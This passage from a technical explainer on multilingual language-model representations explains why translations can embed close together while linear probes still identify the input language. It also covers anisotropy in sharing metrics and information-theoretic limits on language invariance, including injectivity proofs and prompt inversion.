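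They conclude that the methods measure different things and neither reveals a single internal language. A vector can lie in the region typical of Turkish text and still produce English words when decoded early. Evidence that a model's middle layers "think in English" is therefore compatible with near-perfect recovery of the input language from those layers.

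## How can translations lie close together while a probe still separates the languages?

Retrieval depends on the total distance between two vectors, but a linear probe needs only one direction in which the languages differ consistently. The probe can therefore separate the languages even when that difference is too small to change which vectors are nearest neighbours.

### A worked example

Suppose an encoder turns each sentence into 1,024 numbers, and a collection of sentences is half English and half Spanish. The first 1,023 numbers depend only on meaning, and each varies across sentences with a standard deviation of 1. The last number also varies with meaning, but with a standard deviation of only 0.05, and the encoder adds 0.2 to it for English sentences and subtracts 0.2 for Spanish ones. The variation due to meaning is normally distributed and independent between dimensions. If translations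 share exactly the same meaning, an English sentence and its Spanish translation agree in the first 1,023 dimensions and differ by 0.4 in the last.

Retrieval is perfect here. In each of the first 1,023 dimensions, the difference between two unrelated sentences has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their expected squared distance is about 2 × 1,023 = 2,046 and their distance is about √2,046 ≈ 45. These distances have a standard deviation of only about 1, so no unrelated sentence is nearly as close as the translation, which is 0.4 away. Retrieval by cosine similarity is also perfect, because the similarity is about 0.9999 for translations and close to 0 for unrelated sentences.

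The language accounts for almost none of the variance. Adding or subtracting 0.2 contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to a total of about 1,023.04, or 0.004%.

A probe can still identify the language by looking only at the last number and guessing English if it is positive. It makes a mistake only when meaning pushes that number more than 0.2 the wrong way, which is four standard deviations. Its accuracy is

Φ(0.2 / 0.05) = Φ(4) ≈ 99.997%,

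where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. That is about one error in 32,000 sentences. What matters to the probe is the size of the gap relative to the spread within each language along that one direction. If the spread were 0.2 rather than 0.05, accuracy would drop to Φ(1), about 84%, and retrieval would still be perfect.

Real translations don't share their meaning exactly, but the example still works with some noise. Suppose translations also differ at random in each of the first 1,023 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.1. They would then be about 3.2 apart, still far less than 45, and the probe's accuracy wouldn't change. But the score on de Seyssel and colleagues' ABX language test would drop from 99.8% to about 51%, because the random differences add up over 1,023 dimensions and outweigh the gap in the last one.

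A much larger gap needn't hurt retrieval either, if all the candidates are in one language. If English and Spanish were 400 apart instead of 0.4, the Spanish translation of an English sentence would be 400 away, and the other Spanish sentences would be about 402.5 away, because every candidate is across the same gap. The translation would still be the nearest candidate, so weak alignment would hold. Strong alignment would fail, because other English sentences would be only 45 away. So a good score on a test like xsim, where all the candidates are English, is compatible with a language signal of almost any size.

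Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, prove that strong alignment and fully distinct languages can coexist for any number of languages. They start from a space where each concept c has a vector z_c of length 1 and any two different concepts have a cosine similarity below some γ < 1. Each language ℓ gets its own vector u_ℓ of length r, in extra dimensions. Concept c in language ℓ is then the two vectors joined end to end and rescaled to length 1:

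x(c, ℓ) = (z_c ⊕ u_ℓ) / √(1 + r²).

The two parts occupy separate dimensions, so their contributions to similarity simply add:

cos(x(c, ℓ), x(d, m)) = (z_c · z_d + u_ℓ · u_m) / (1 + r²).

When two representations are translations of each other, the first term is 1. When they express different concepts, the first term is below γ and the second is at most r². Translations therefore always score higher than different concepts if cos(u_ℓ, u_m) > 1 − (1 − γ)/r² for every pair of languages. If γ = 0.9 and r = 1, the cosine between every pair of language vectors must be above 0.9. Translations then score above 0.95, and different concepts score below it even within the same language.

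In this space a linear probe would make no errors, because all vectors in a language end with the same u_ℓ. The number of extra dimensions grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, and 30 are enough for 7,000 languages. The proof doesn't show that a good multilingual space must reveal the language, because Bafna and colleagues require translations to have distinct vectors. They acknowledge that placing translations at the same point would trivially satisfy their other conditions.

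### The offset between languages in real encoders

SONAR appears to have this geometry for English and Spanish. In a small informal experiment with about 300 English sentences and their Spanish translations, translations were always closer together than two random sentences. The experiment also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much a set of vectors varies along them. The second component clearly separated English from Spanish, while the first reflected something other than language.

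Subtracting each English vector from its Spanish counterpart gave nearly the same difference for every pair. Adding the average difference to an English vector produced a vector nearly identical to the Spanish one, and SONAR's decoder still generated the same text.

PCA can rank language second even when translations are this close, because meaning spreads its variance over hundreds of directions, while a constant offset between languages puts all of its variance into one. If the gap in the worked example were 4, the language direction would have a variance of 4, compared with 1 for each direction of meaning, and PCA would rank it first. Language would still account for only 0.4% of the total variance, and translations would be 4 apart, compared with 45 for unrelated sentences.

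The SONAR result is only suggestive. It covers two fairly similar languages, and the sentences were short, written by a language model, and may have covered a narrow range of topics. Nobody trained a probe or tested the separation on new sentences. SONAR's encoder also receives a token naming the input language, so the offset might come from that token rather than from the words. The unchanged output shows only that the decoder didn't visibly use the offset on these sentences. An idiom such as "I'm a bit blue", whose meaning changes when translated word for word, would be a harder test.

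Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, measured the size of such offsets on a much larger set of languages. The model was a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB, SONAR's starting point. Mathewson took words for 101 basic concepts, such as "water" and "dog", in 135 languages, and split each word's vector into four parts:

vector = overall average + concept + language + remainder.

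The language part is the difference between a language's average vector and the overall average. When the encoder received each word by itself, the concept accounted for 44.7% of the variance, the language for 25.7% and the remainder for 29.6%. When the word appeared inside an English sentence ("I saw a … near the river"), the language's share fell to 3.8% and the concept's rose to 64.4%.

Both shares are far larger than 0.004%, so real encoders can give a probe a much stronger language signal than the worked example does. But neither share is a good estimate for ordinary sentences. The English sentence gives every word the same context, which would make the vectors more alike in any encoder. When the words are isolated, the input is little more than the word and a token naming its language, and that token could account for a good part of the 25.7%.

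The idea that a vector is the sum of a language part and a meaning part is older than these models. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* adopted it as a hypothesis about mBERT. The intuition is that a language's average vector would capture the language because common function words such as "the" appear in most sentences and strongly affect the average, while content that varies between sentences mostly cancels out.

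Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, tested how far a simple shift explains the differences between languages in XLM-R, an encoder trained to fill in missing words. For each of 88 languages, they computed the average vector and the main directions in which the vectors vary around it (typically 335 out of 768), which together define a region for that language. When they projected one language's vectors onto another language's region, XLM-R became much worse at predicting missing words. When they first centred the second region on the original language's average, predictions in the middle layers were only moderately worse than with the original language's own region.

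In layers 6 to 11, the average difference in shape between the languages' regions was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees. Each language's vectors therefore form a cloud of roughly the same shape in a different place, which helps a linear probe separate them.

Not all embeddings align this well. In *Steering beyond Language*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) made sentence embeddings from Llama 2 7B, a general-purpose model, by prompting it to condense each sentence into one word and keeping the last token's vector. Across 18 languages, a sentence was more similar to an unrelated sentence in its own language than to its translation 36.2% of the time. On average, translations were 85.6% as far apart in cosine distance as unrelated sentences in the same language. The 36.2% figure understates how far these embeddings are from strong alignment, because each comparison included only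 one unrelated sentence.

### Sharing metrics and where they look

A measure of how much languages share a space can miss the language signal completely if it relies on the wrong directions. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found this problem in one of the four metrics they compared on 21 language models. The models range from 125 million to 14 billion parameters and come from five families: BLOOM, XGLM, Qwen3, SmolLM3 and OPT, which was trained on little besides English. They used 1,012 parallel sentences in each of ten languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish).

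The four metrics are:

- Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether pairs of sentences that are similar in one language are also similar in the other.
- Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), which takes each number in the vector separately, correlates its values across parallel sentences in two languages, and averages the sizes of the correlations.
- GMM dominance, which uses PCA to keep only the highest-variance directions, enough to cover 98% of the variance, and fits one bell-shaped cloud per language in what remains. The score is the share of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own.
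- Interlingual local overlap (ILO), which finds each token's five nearest neighbours using all dimensions. For each language it takes two shares: the tokens whose neighbours include at least three other languages, and the other languages that appear as neighbours anywhere. The score is the harmonic mean of the two.

Higher scores are supposed to mean more sharing. The table shows GMM dominance and ILO at the layer where each peaks, and CKA and ANC averaged over layers. Transfer is accuracy in other languages after training on English examples. The last column is the number of PCA directions needed to cover 98% of the variance at the layer where sharing peaks.

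| Model | GMM dominance | ILO | CKA | ANC | Transfer | Directions for 98% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1,702 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 2 |

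The metrics differ most on XGLM-4.5B. It has the same near-zero GMM dominance score as OPT-6.7B, but ILO ranks it above BLOOM-7.1B. Its transfer score is also much closer to BLOOM's than to OPT's.

### Anisotropy

Holmström and colleagues attribute the disagreement to anisotropy, which means a model's vectors are spread unevenly across the available directions. Anisotropy takes two forms that are easy to confuse.

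In the first, all vectors share a large common offset, so they point in roughly the same direction and have high cosine similarity. Adding a fixed vector of length 100 to every sentence in the worked example would raise the cosine similarity of unrelated sentences from about 0 to about 0.91, without changing the distances between them or making the language harder to detect. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) reports such an offset in a multilingual embedding model. The model's average vector has a length of 0.85 on English text and 0.84 on text in ten languages, and the two averages are only 13 degrees apart. If the individual vectors have length 1, two random texts have an average cosine similarity of about 0.84² ≈ 0.71. An offset this similar across languages is mostly a property of the model, so it carries little information about the input language.

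The second form concentrates the variance in a few directions. In all the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models that Holmström and colleagues studied, and in every BLOOM model above 560 million parameters, two directions cover 98% of the variance at the layer where GMM dominance peaks. The procedure allows no fewer than two, so a single direction might be enough. XGLM and OPT need hundreds or thousands of directions, even though their random vectors also have high cosine similarities.

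To find out what PCA was discarding, Holmström and colleagues trained linear probes on three versions of each layer's vectors: the full vectors, the high-variance directions that GMM dominance uses, and the directions it discards. On the full vectors, the probes reached at least 96% accuracy at every layer of every model. In the middle layers of the affected models, probes on the high-variance directions fell to the chance level of 10%, while probes on the discarded directions reached 96–99%. The affected layers were 7 to 19 in BLOOM-7.1B, 1 to 28 in SmolLM3-3B, and 19 to 23 consecutive layers in each Qwen3 model. This reversal did not occur at any layer of OPT or XGLM, and in BLOOM-560M accuracy on the high-variance directions fell only to 77%.

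This explains why GMM dominance indicates sharing. If the retained directions contain no information about the language, the ten clouds are practically identical, and a token's own cloud fits best only about one time in ten. The metric would then be about 0.9, and Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B score 0.90 and 0.89. These scores probably reflect PCA's removal of the directions in which the languages differ, rather than extensive mixing of languages. The worked example would show a milder version of this effect. PCA would keep about 1,003 of the 1,024 directions to cover 98% of the variance and drop the rest, including the language direction, which varies least.

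The extreme concentration of variance may come from a few tokens with huge vectors. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the first token's vector grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in several models, including BLOOM 1.7B and Qwen2 7B. They prove that one sufficiently large vector makes a single direction dominate the whole set of vectors. When they blocked this growth in Llama 3 8B, most of the concentration disappeared. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that the jump in size occurs at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B, one of the models that Holmström and colleagues tested. The enlarged vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the input.

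A rough calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that one token in 40 comes first in its sentence, and its vector is 1,000 times as long as the others and always points the same way. That direction would hold more than 99.99% of the variance, but it would mostly separate first tokens from the rest rather than one language from another.

If this is the cause, Holmström and colleagues may be misleading when they describe language identity as "relocated" to the discarded directions. The language directions could stay where they were while one very large new direction pushes them below the 98% cut-off. Probe accuracy on the full vectors never drops below 96%, which fits this reading.

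Holmström and colleagues are less convincing on why CKA varies little between model families. They attribute this to a shared direction that inflates similarity, but they subtract the average vector before computing CKA, which removes any constant offset. High-variance directions that remain after the subtraction are a more likely cause.

ILO uses every dimension and depends on which vectors are neighbours, so these problems affect it less. Subtracting the average vector changed a model's peak ILO by at most 0.010. SmolLM3's peak of 0.70 implies that at least 54% of its tokens have three or more other languages among their five nearest neighbours. At that layer, a linear probe on the full vectors identifies the language at least 96% of the time. As in the worked example, the languages in this real model are thoroughly mixed among near neighbours but still easy to separate along the right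 directions.

### Does neighbourhood overlap predict transfer?

To find out whether overlap between neighbourhoods is connected to how well a model handles other languages, Holmström and colleagues trained each of the 21 models on English examples of five tasks: reading comprehension, logical inference between sentences, commonsense reasoning, topic classification and finding answers in a text. They then tested the trained models on up to nine other languages and averaged the scores.

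A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The rank correlation with transfer was 0.90 for ILO, 0.84 for ANC, 0.52 for GMM dominance and 0.14 for CKA. Controlling for model size lowered ILO's correlation to 0.84. Its correlation was significant on each of the five tasks.

ANC did as well as ILO on both checks, so the reason to prefer ILO comes from a third. The researchers shuffled the transfer scores among models of the same family, which preserves the differences between families but removes any link between the metric and transfer within a family. Only 1.4% of shuffles gave a correlation as high as the real one for ILO, compared with 40% for ANC. ANC's correlation may therefore come mostly from differences between strong families such as Qwen3 and weak ones such as OPT. Without OPT, ILO's correlation falls to 0.78 and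 ANC's to 0.64.

The 0.90 is still easy to overrate because the models come from only five families, and members of a family share most of their design and training data. The largest XGLM model, XGLM-7.5B, is an exception, with the best average transfer in the family (about 0.60) but the lowest ILO (0.24). Holmström and colleagues also point out that more diverse training data could improve both overlap and transfer without either causing the other.

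Instruction tuning also raises both metrics in BLOOM-560M, GMM dominance from 0.21 to 0.84 and ILO from 0.25 to 0.37. But the number of directions covering 98% of the variance falls from 20 to 2, so much of the increase in GMM dominance is probably the artefact described above. The smaller rise in ILO is better evidence that the languages moved closer together.

### Related languages have related directions

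With more than two languages, the differences between them span more than one direction, but fewer than one per language. Mathewson found that the offsets of 135 languages, measured on isolated words, occupy an effective 13 dimensions, compared with 39 for the 101 concepts. (Effective dimension counts the directions that share the variance, giving less weight to minor ones.) Many languages must therefore share directions, and related languages share the most.

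*CLaS-Bench* (2026) found that the directions researchers use to push a model towards a chosen language are very similar within each of the Romance, Germanic and Slavic families. Chang and colleagues also found that XLM-R's middle layers group languages loosely by family, while its early layers and last layer, which are closest to the input and output tokens, group them more by script.

Shared spelling can't fully explain the family pattern. Mathewson compared the distance between two languages' vectors with how different their words sound. Within subfamilies, the rank correlation was 0.65, and it was still about 0.6 for pairs with different scripts. Across all pairs of 88 languages, it was only 0.13 for words in the English sentence and 0.24 for isolated words. Most of those pairs are unrelated, and nearly all unrelated languages sound about equally different by this measure.

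Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, asked whether the direction from one language to another is independent of the direction between two others. They studied four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The eight languages make 28 pairs, so each model has 28 directions to compare.

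The researchers estimated the directions from output vectors. A language model has one output vector for each token in its vocabulary, and it scores each possible next token by multiplying that token's vector by its representation of the text so far. For English and French, they collected pairs of translated words, like "cat" and "chat", keeping only words that are a single token. They subtracted one word's output vector from the other's and averaged the differences over all pairs.

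Ordinary angles between such directions can mislead, because output vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. Marinov and colleagues therefore replaced the usual inner product with

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. This gives less weight to directions in which all words vary a lot. Take two dimensions with variances of 100 and 1, and the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their ordinary cosine similarity is 0.98, so they look almost identical. The adjusted inner product is 10 × 10/100 − 1 × 1/1 = 0, which makes them perpendicular. The large first component was only what one would expect from the spread of the vocabulary.

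With this adjustment, most pairs of directions with no language in common were close to perpendicular. The exceptions mostly involved similar languages. For example, the Italian-to-Portuguese direction partly separated French text from Spanish text, although neither language was used to estimate it. Directions that share a language should overlap, since English-to-French and English-to-German both subtract English.

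These exceptions are better evidence than the perpendicularity itself because, as Marinov and colleagues acknowledge, directions in a space with thousands of dimensions can be nearly perpendicular by chance. Their result is also compatible with the strong family similarities in *CLaS-Bench*, because a direction between two Romance languages leaves out whatever they share.

Marinov and colleagues also report that the languages in each family form a simplex (a triangle for three languages, a tetrahedron for four). The four Germanic languages form a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to a direction for the Germanic family as a whole. The tetrahedron alone is weak evidence, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form one. The perpendicular family direction is more informative, because it suggests that the models represent what Germanic languages share separately from what distinguishes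 German from Dutch. Closely related languages are also closer together within the shape.

All eight languages are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet, and some of the overlap comes from spelling conventions. Directions involving German, for instance, are related to a direction for capital letters, because German capitalises its nouns. The method also starts from single words at the model's output, so it provides only indirect evidence about the middle-layer sentence vectors that most language probes use.

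## Can a useful model carry no information about its input language?

A useful representation can carry no information about the input language only if people write about the same subjects in every language and the encoder gives a text and its translations exactly the same vector. Parallel collections nearly meet the first condition, but ordinary text doesn't. Ordinary language models don't meet the second, at least in exact arithmetic.

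### Identical distributions for every language

Informational invariance means that I(L; Z) = 0, where L is the language and Z the representation. Written out in full, the mutual information is

I(L; Z) = Σ_l p(l) Σ_z p(z | l) log₂ [ p(z | l) / p(z) ].

For each language l, the inner sum measures how far the distribution of that language's vectors differs from the distribution for all languages together. This sum is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The total is therefore zero only if every language has the same distribution of vectors.

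Two languages' vectors can have the same average and still reveal which language the input was in. If English vectors were more spread out than Spanish ones, a classifier could beat chance by guessing English for every vector far from the average.

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) defines invariance in the same way, as independence from a "nuisance", a variable that affects the data but carries no information about the task. If the task is to represent meaning, language is a nuisance by this definition only when it is independent of meaning, which it usually isn't in ordinary text.

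### When languages differ in subject matter

*The Source-Target Domain Mismatch Problem in Machine Translation* (2019) gives two reasons why content differs between languages. Some topics are more popular in one language than in another, and word frequencies differ even within a topic. In writing about travel, for example, "Everest" might be more common than "Yosemite" in one language and less common in another. A perfect translation of a text about Everest would still be about Everest, so it would still be evidence of the original language.

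Suppose that a collection is half English and half Spanish. 80% of the English texts are about football and 20% are about cooking, while the Spanish texts have the opposite proportions. An encoder that records only the topic gives translations identical vectors. But the topic still carries 0.28 bits of information about the language, enough to guess it correctly 80% of the time.

Conditional invariance allows for this. It requires I(L; Z | M) = 0, where M is the meaning: among texts that mean the same thing, the vector must reveal nothing about the language. The topic encoder satisfies this condition if M is the topic. For any representation from which the meaning can be recovered, the chain rule for mutual information gives

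I(L; Z) = I(L; M) + I(L; Z | M).

The first term is the information that the subject matter gives about the language, and the second is the additional information in the vector. A better encoder can reduce the second term to zero, but it can reduce the first only by losing some of the meaning.

*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) calculates how much information about M must be lost to make Z independent of L. Z can keep at most H(M) − Δ·H(L), where Δ measures how strongly M depends on L. Δ is 0 if M and L are independent, so no information has to be lost, and 1 if they are identical, so all of it does.

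In the football example Δ is 0.6, the gap between 80% and 20%, so an encoder can keep at most 0.4 of the 1 bit of topic information. It could reach this limit by labeling 20 football texts and 20 cooking texts correctly out of every 100 in each language, and giving the other 60 a single neutral code. Those 60 are all football in English and all cooking in Spanish. The codes then have the same distribution in both languages, but for the 60% of texts with the neutral code, the two topics are equally likely.

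Independence from language doesn't guarantee conditional invariance either. Suppose that in each of two languages, half the texts are about football and half are about cooking. An encoder maps English football and Spanish cooking to 0, and English cooking and Spanish football to 1. Half the codes in each language are then 0 and half are 1, so the code alone carries no information about language. But someone who also knows the topic can determine the language from the code with certainty. This encoder would fail a retrieval test, because it never gives a text and its translation the same code.

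### What parallel sentences isolate

Conditional invariance would be hard to measure on ordinary text. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) explains that conditioning splits the data into groups, so the measurement needs large samples. If all the sentences in a group must have exactly the same meaning, most groups in an ordinary collection will contain only one sentence.

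Parallel sentences avoid this problem because every meaning occurs once in every language. Language and meaning are then independent, so I(L; M) = 0, and the chain rule gives

I(L; Z | M) = I(L; Z) + I(L; M | Z) ≥ I(L; Z).

Any information about the language that a probe finds on parallel sentences is therefore a lower bound on the conditional leakage.

Real translations have only approximately the same meaning. Spanish speakers, for instance, choose between a familiar and a formal "you", a distinction that the English "you" doesn't make. An encoder that recorded the formality of each sentence would therefore reveal something about the language, but this would hardly be a failure to represent meaning. If such differences accounted for 0.05 of the 0.95 bits that the vectors held about the language, the conditional leakage would be 0.90 bits. Subtracting those bits matters much more for a probe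 that barely beats chance than for one that is right 99% of the time.

There is also no neutral way to choose how finely M divides meanings. If M is only the topic, ordinary differences in content count as leakage. If M is so fine that it includes the exact wording, I(L; Z | M) is zero for every encoder, because the vector depends only on the text. Conditional invariance is a substantive claim only if M is between these extremes, such as "what a competent translator would preserve".

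### What an encoder can add or remove

An encoder that receives only the text can't know more about the language than the text reveals. The data-processing inequality expresses this as

I(L; Z) ≤ I(L; text).

Some models, such as SONAR, take a token naming the language as input along with the text. The same inequality holds for them with the whole input on the right-hand side, but that side then equals H(L), because the token identifies the language.

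If some function can recover the text from Z, applying it is another processing step, so I(L; text) ≤ I(L; Z) also holds and the two quantities must be equal. This is why Pimentel and colleagues could argue that encoding loses no information if every sentence gets its own vectors.

Pimentel and colleagues support the assumption of unique vectors with a counting argument. There are only countably many sentences, while the vectors come from an uncountable space, so even vectors drawn at random from a normal distribution would have zero probability of coinciding. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, because a trained network doesn't draw its vectors at random. An encoder could give every sentence the same vector even though the space is uncountable. They also set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

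### Different prompts get different vectors

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, provide a proof for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. In these models, the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token's vector is the only one that depends on the whole prompt. The theorem says that if s and s′ are different prompts, then with probability one

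r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T),

where r is the last token's final vector and θ_T are the model's weights after T steps of training. The probability is over the random starting weights. The vocabulary, the maximum prompt length and T can be as large as one likes, provided they are finite. A map that never sends two inputs to the same output is injective.

The proof has three steps.

1. **Collisions need exceptional weights.** Take two prompts and consider the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
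2. **Random starting weights avoid collisions.** To rule out "zero everywhere", the researchers construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ at an early token, for instance, they set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to that token. Starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution then have zero probability of causing a collision.
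3. **Training doesn't create collisions.** A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but outside a set with no volume it can't flatten a region. The weights therefore still have a continuous distribution after any finite number of steps, and still avoid collisions with probability one.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, illustrates the first two steps. It represents "cat" by a and "gato" by ab. The difference is a(1 − b), which is zero only if a = 0 or b = 1. These are two lines in the plane of possible weights, and a point chosen at random has zero probability of landing on either. A real model has billions of weights and a huge number of possible prompt pairs, but the number of pairs is finite, so the sets of weights that give some pair the same representation still have zero volume when combined.

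Someone could produce a collision deliberately, for example by giving two words in the vocabulary the same input vector. The theorem rules out only collisions that arise from random initialisation and ordinary training.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models from six families: GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 10⁻⁶. The smallest distance in the final layer was 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.02 for Phi-4-mini. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.001. The closest pairs they inspected were nearly identical pieces of Python code, typically differing only in blank lines at the end.

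In a second test, they appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors. They compared up to 343 billion pairs per model and again found no collisions. The experiments cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so they support the theorem but don't establish it independently. The prompts came from English Wikipedia, two general text collections and Python code. They weren't translations of one another, so the experiments don't measure how far apart the vectors for translations are.

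### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues turn the result into an algorithm, SIPIT, which reconstructs a prompt from the vectors at every position in one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so if the prompt is "El gato duerme" and each word is one token, the algorithm tries tokens from the vocabulary until "El" reproduces that vector. It then keeps "El" fixed and tries second tokens until "gato" reproduces the second vector, and does the same for "duerme". For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it needs at most T × V attempts.

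In practice it needs far fewer, because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried tokens in random order. On two larger models, it tried less than 0.25% of the vocabulary per token on average.

According to the theorem, the last token's vector alone determines the prompt, but SIPIT needs more than that vector to recover it. The researchers leave for future work an efficient way to do so from that vector alone.

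### From unique prompts to language identity

If every prompt has its own vector, the data-processing inequality becomes an equality:

I(L; Z) = I(L; text) = H(L) − H(L | text).

The last term is the uncertainty about the language that remains after reading the text. It comes only from strings valid in more than one language, such as "No." or "Hotel" in English and Spanish. If 1% of the texts in a half-English, half-Spanish collection were such strings, equally common in both languages, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.01 bits and the vectors would contain 0.99 of the 1 bit. Full sentences are rarely ambiguous, although closely related varieties have more sentences in common.

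The last-token vectors of a decoder-only model carry information about the input language even when meaning is held fixed. A sentence and its translation are almost always different strings, so they get different vectors, and anyone who could decode the vectors perfectly could tell which was which. Exact informational invariance therefore fails for these vectors in both its marginal and its conditional forms.

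*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small change to the proof extends the result from vectors to the model's next-token probabilities. So even functional invariance, the claim that later parts of a model treat translations alike, can only be approximate in these models. The probabilities after an English prompt and its Spanish translation may be close enough to make no practical difference, but they won't be exactly equal.

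### Where the theorem stops

The theorem requires real-analytic components, which rules out the activation function ReLU because its graph has a corner at zero. This restriction matters little for current models. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known ones, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS, and all used real-analytic activation functions.

Finite precision is a more serious gap. The proof treats weights and vectors as real numbers, but computers round them. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) points out that the proof also doesn't cover common training practices such as clipping gradients or updating the weights in low precision. He looked for collisions among the last-token vectors of several Llama 3 and Qwen models and found none at the models' normal precision or when he rounded each number to 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided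 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in deeper layers.

Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, but the two results are compatible. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different model that still computes fairly precise vectors, whereas rounding the vectors themselves to a coarse grid makes all vectors in the same cell identical.

A few collisions would remove little information about the input language. If rounding merges two English prompts, no information about the language is lost. The representation would be language-invariant only if English and Spanish prompts collided with each other throughout the collection, in matching proportions.

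Vectors can also become too close to distinguish without being equal. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, prove that repeating the last token of a sequence changes the final vector less and less as the sequence gets longer, provided that the influence of position fades with distance. At some length, the difference falls below the computer's precision. In a related failure, Gemini 1.5 started answering "one" at around 300 digits when they asked for the last digit of a run of ones ending in a zero. This loss of precision probably wouldn't hide the language of a sentence, because an English sentence and its Spanish translation differ in nearly every token rather than in one.

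The result also depends on which vector is examined. Von Strauss proves that at each layer, either almost all choices of weights give every pair of prompts distinct vectors, or some pair shares a vector whatever the weights are. Layer 0, where Kim and Lee's probes were at chance, is an example of the second case, because all prompts ending in the same token share a vector there. The theorem doesn't cover the average over all token vectors, which Martins and Dunn used, even though their model is decoder-only.

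The theorem doesn't apply to pooled sentence encoders such as LaBSE and SONAR. Their tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and they compress the whole sentence into a single vector. A similar proof may be possible because averaging is smooth, but whether such encoders are injective is still an open question.

A discrete intermediate step can bring a model much closer to invariance. For example, a system could translate every input into English and then encode only the English text. "El gato duerme en el sofá" and "The cat is sleeping on the sofa" could then become the same string and get the same vector. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because choosing words isn't a smooth operation. Some information about the input language would probably remain, since Bjerva and colleagues found traces of the source language in English translations.

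*Constrained latent state modeling* (2026) reports an encouraging result from outside language. The encoder received twelve channels of measurements, some of which depended on a nuisance variable. When the researchers trained it to reconstruct and predict only the six channels that didn't depend on the nuisance, a classifier identified the nuisance from its representation 25.8% of the time, where chance is 25%. The representation still predicted the system's state five steps ahead with an R² of 0.949, where 1 is perfect. Training a sentence encoder only to produce English translations is loosely analogous, but the researchers had to know in advance which channels were free of the nuisance.

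### How hard is the information to read?

Injectivity guarantees that the information is present, but not that it is easy to extract. Encrypting a text loses none of its information, but a linear probe on the encrypted version would be useless. A network could in principle scramble language identity in the same way, or encode it in differences too small for a classifier to learn from a realistic amount of data. The high accuracy of linear probes is therefore an empirical finding that doesn't follow from the theorem.

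Even recovering the text takes some effort. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried to reconstruct ten-token English prompts from GPT-2 Small's weights and its final-layer vectors at every position. For each position, their method starts with an arbitrary input vector and adjusts it until the model's output matches the target. It then finds the nearest real tokens and checks which one fits.

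| Method | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard settings | 73% | 17.8 |
| More steps and more candidate tokens | 96% | 30.6 |
| SIPIT | 100% | 0.65 |

These figures are for the same 100 prompts. On larger samples, the first two settings recovered 66.9% and 97.5%. SIPIT, which checks real tokens at every step, was faster and more accurate, so much of the difficulty came from the search method rather than from missing information.

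Słowikowski and Majewski's method failed mostly on very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, because many other vectors are similar to theirs. It rarely failed on names, technical terms or digits. A few recovered words are usually enough to identify a language, so identifying the language is much easier than recovering the text, and a linear probe doesn't need to recover any words to do it.

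### A lower bound on translation error

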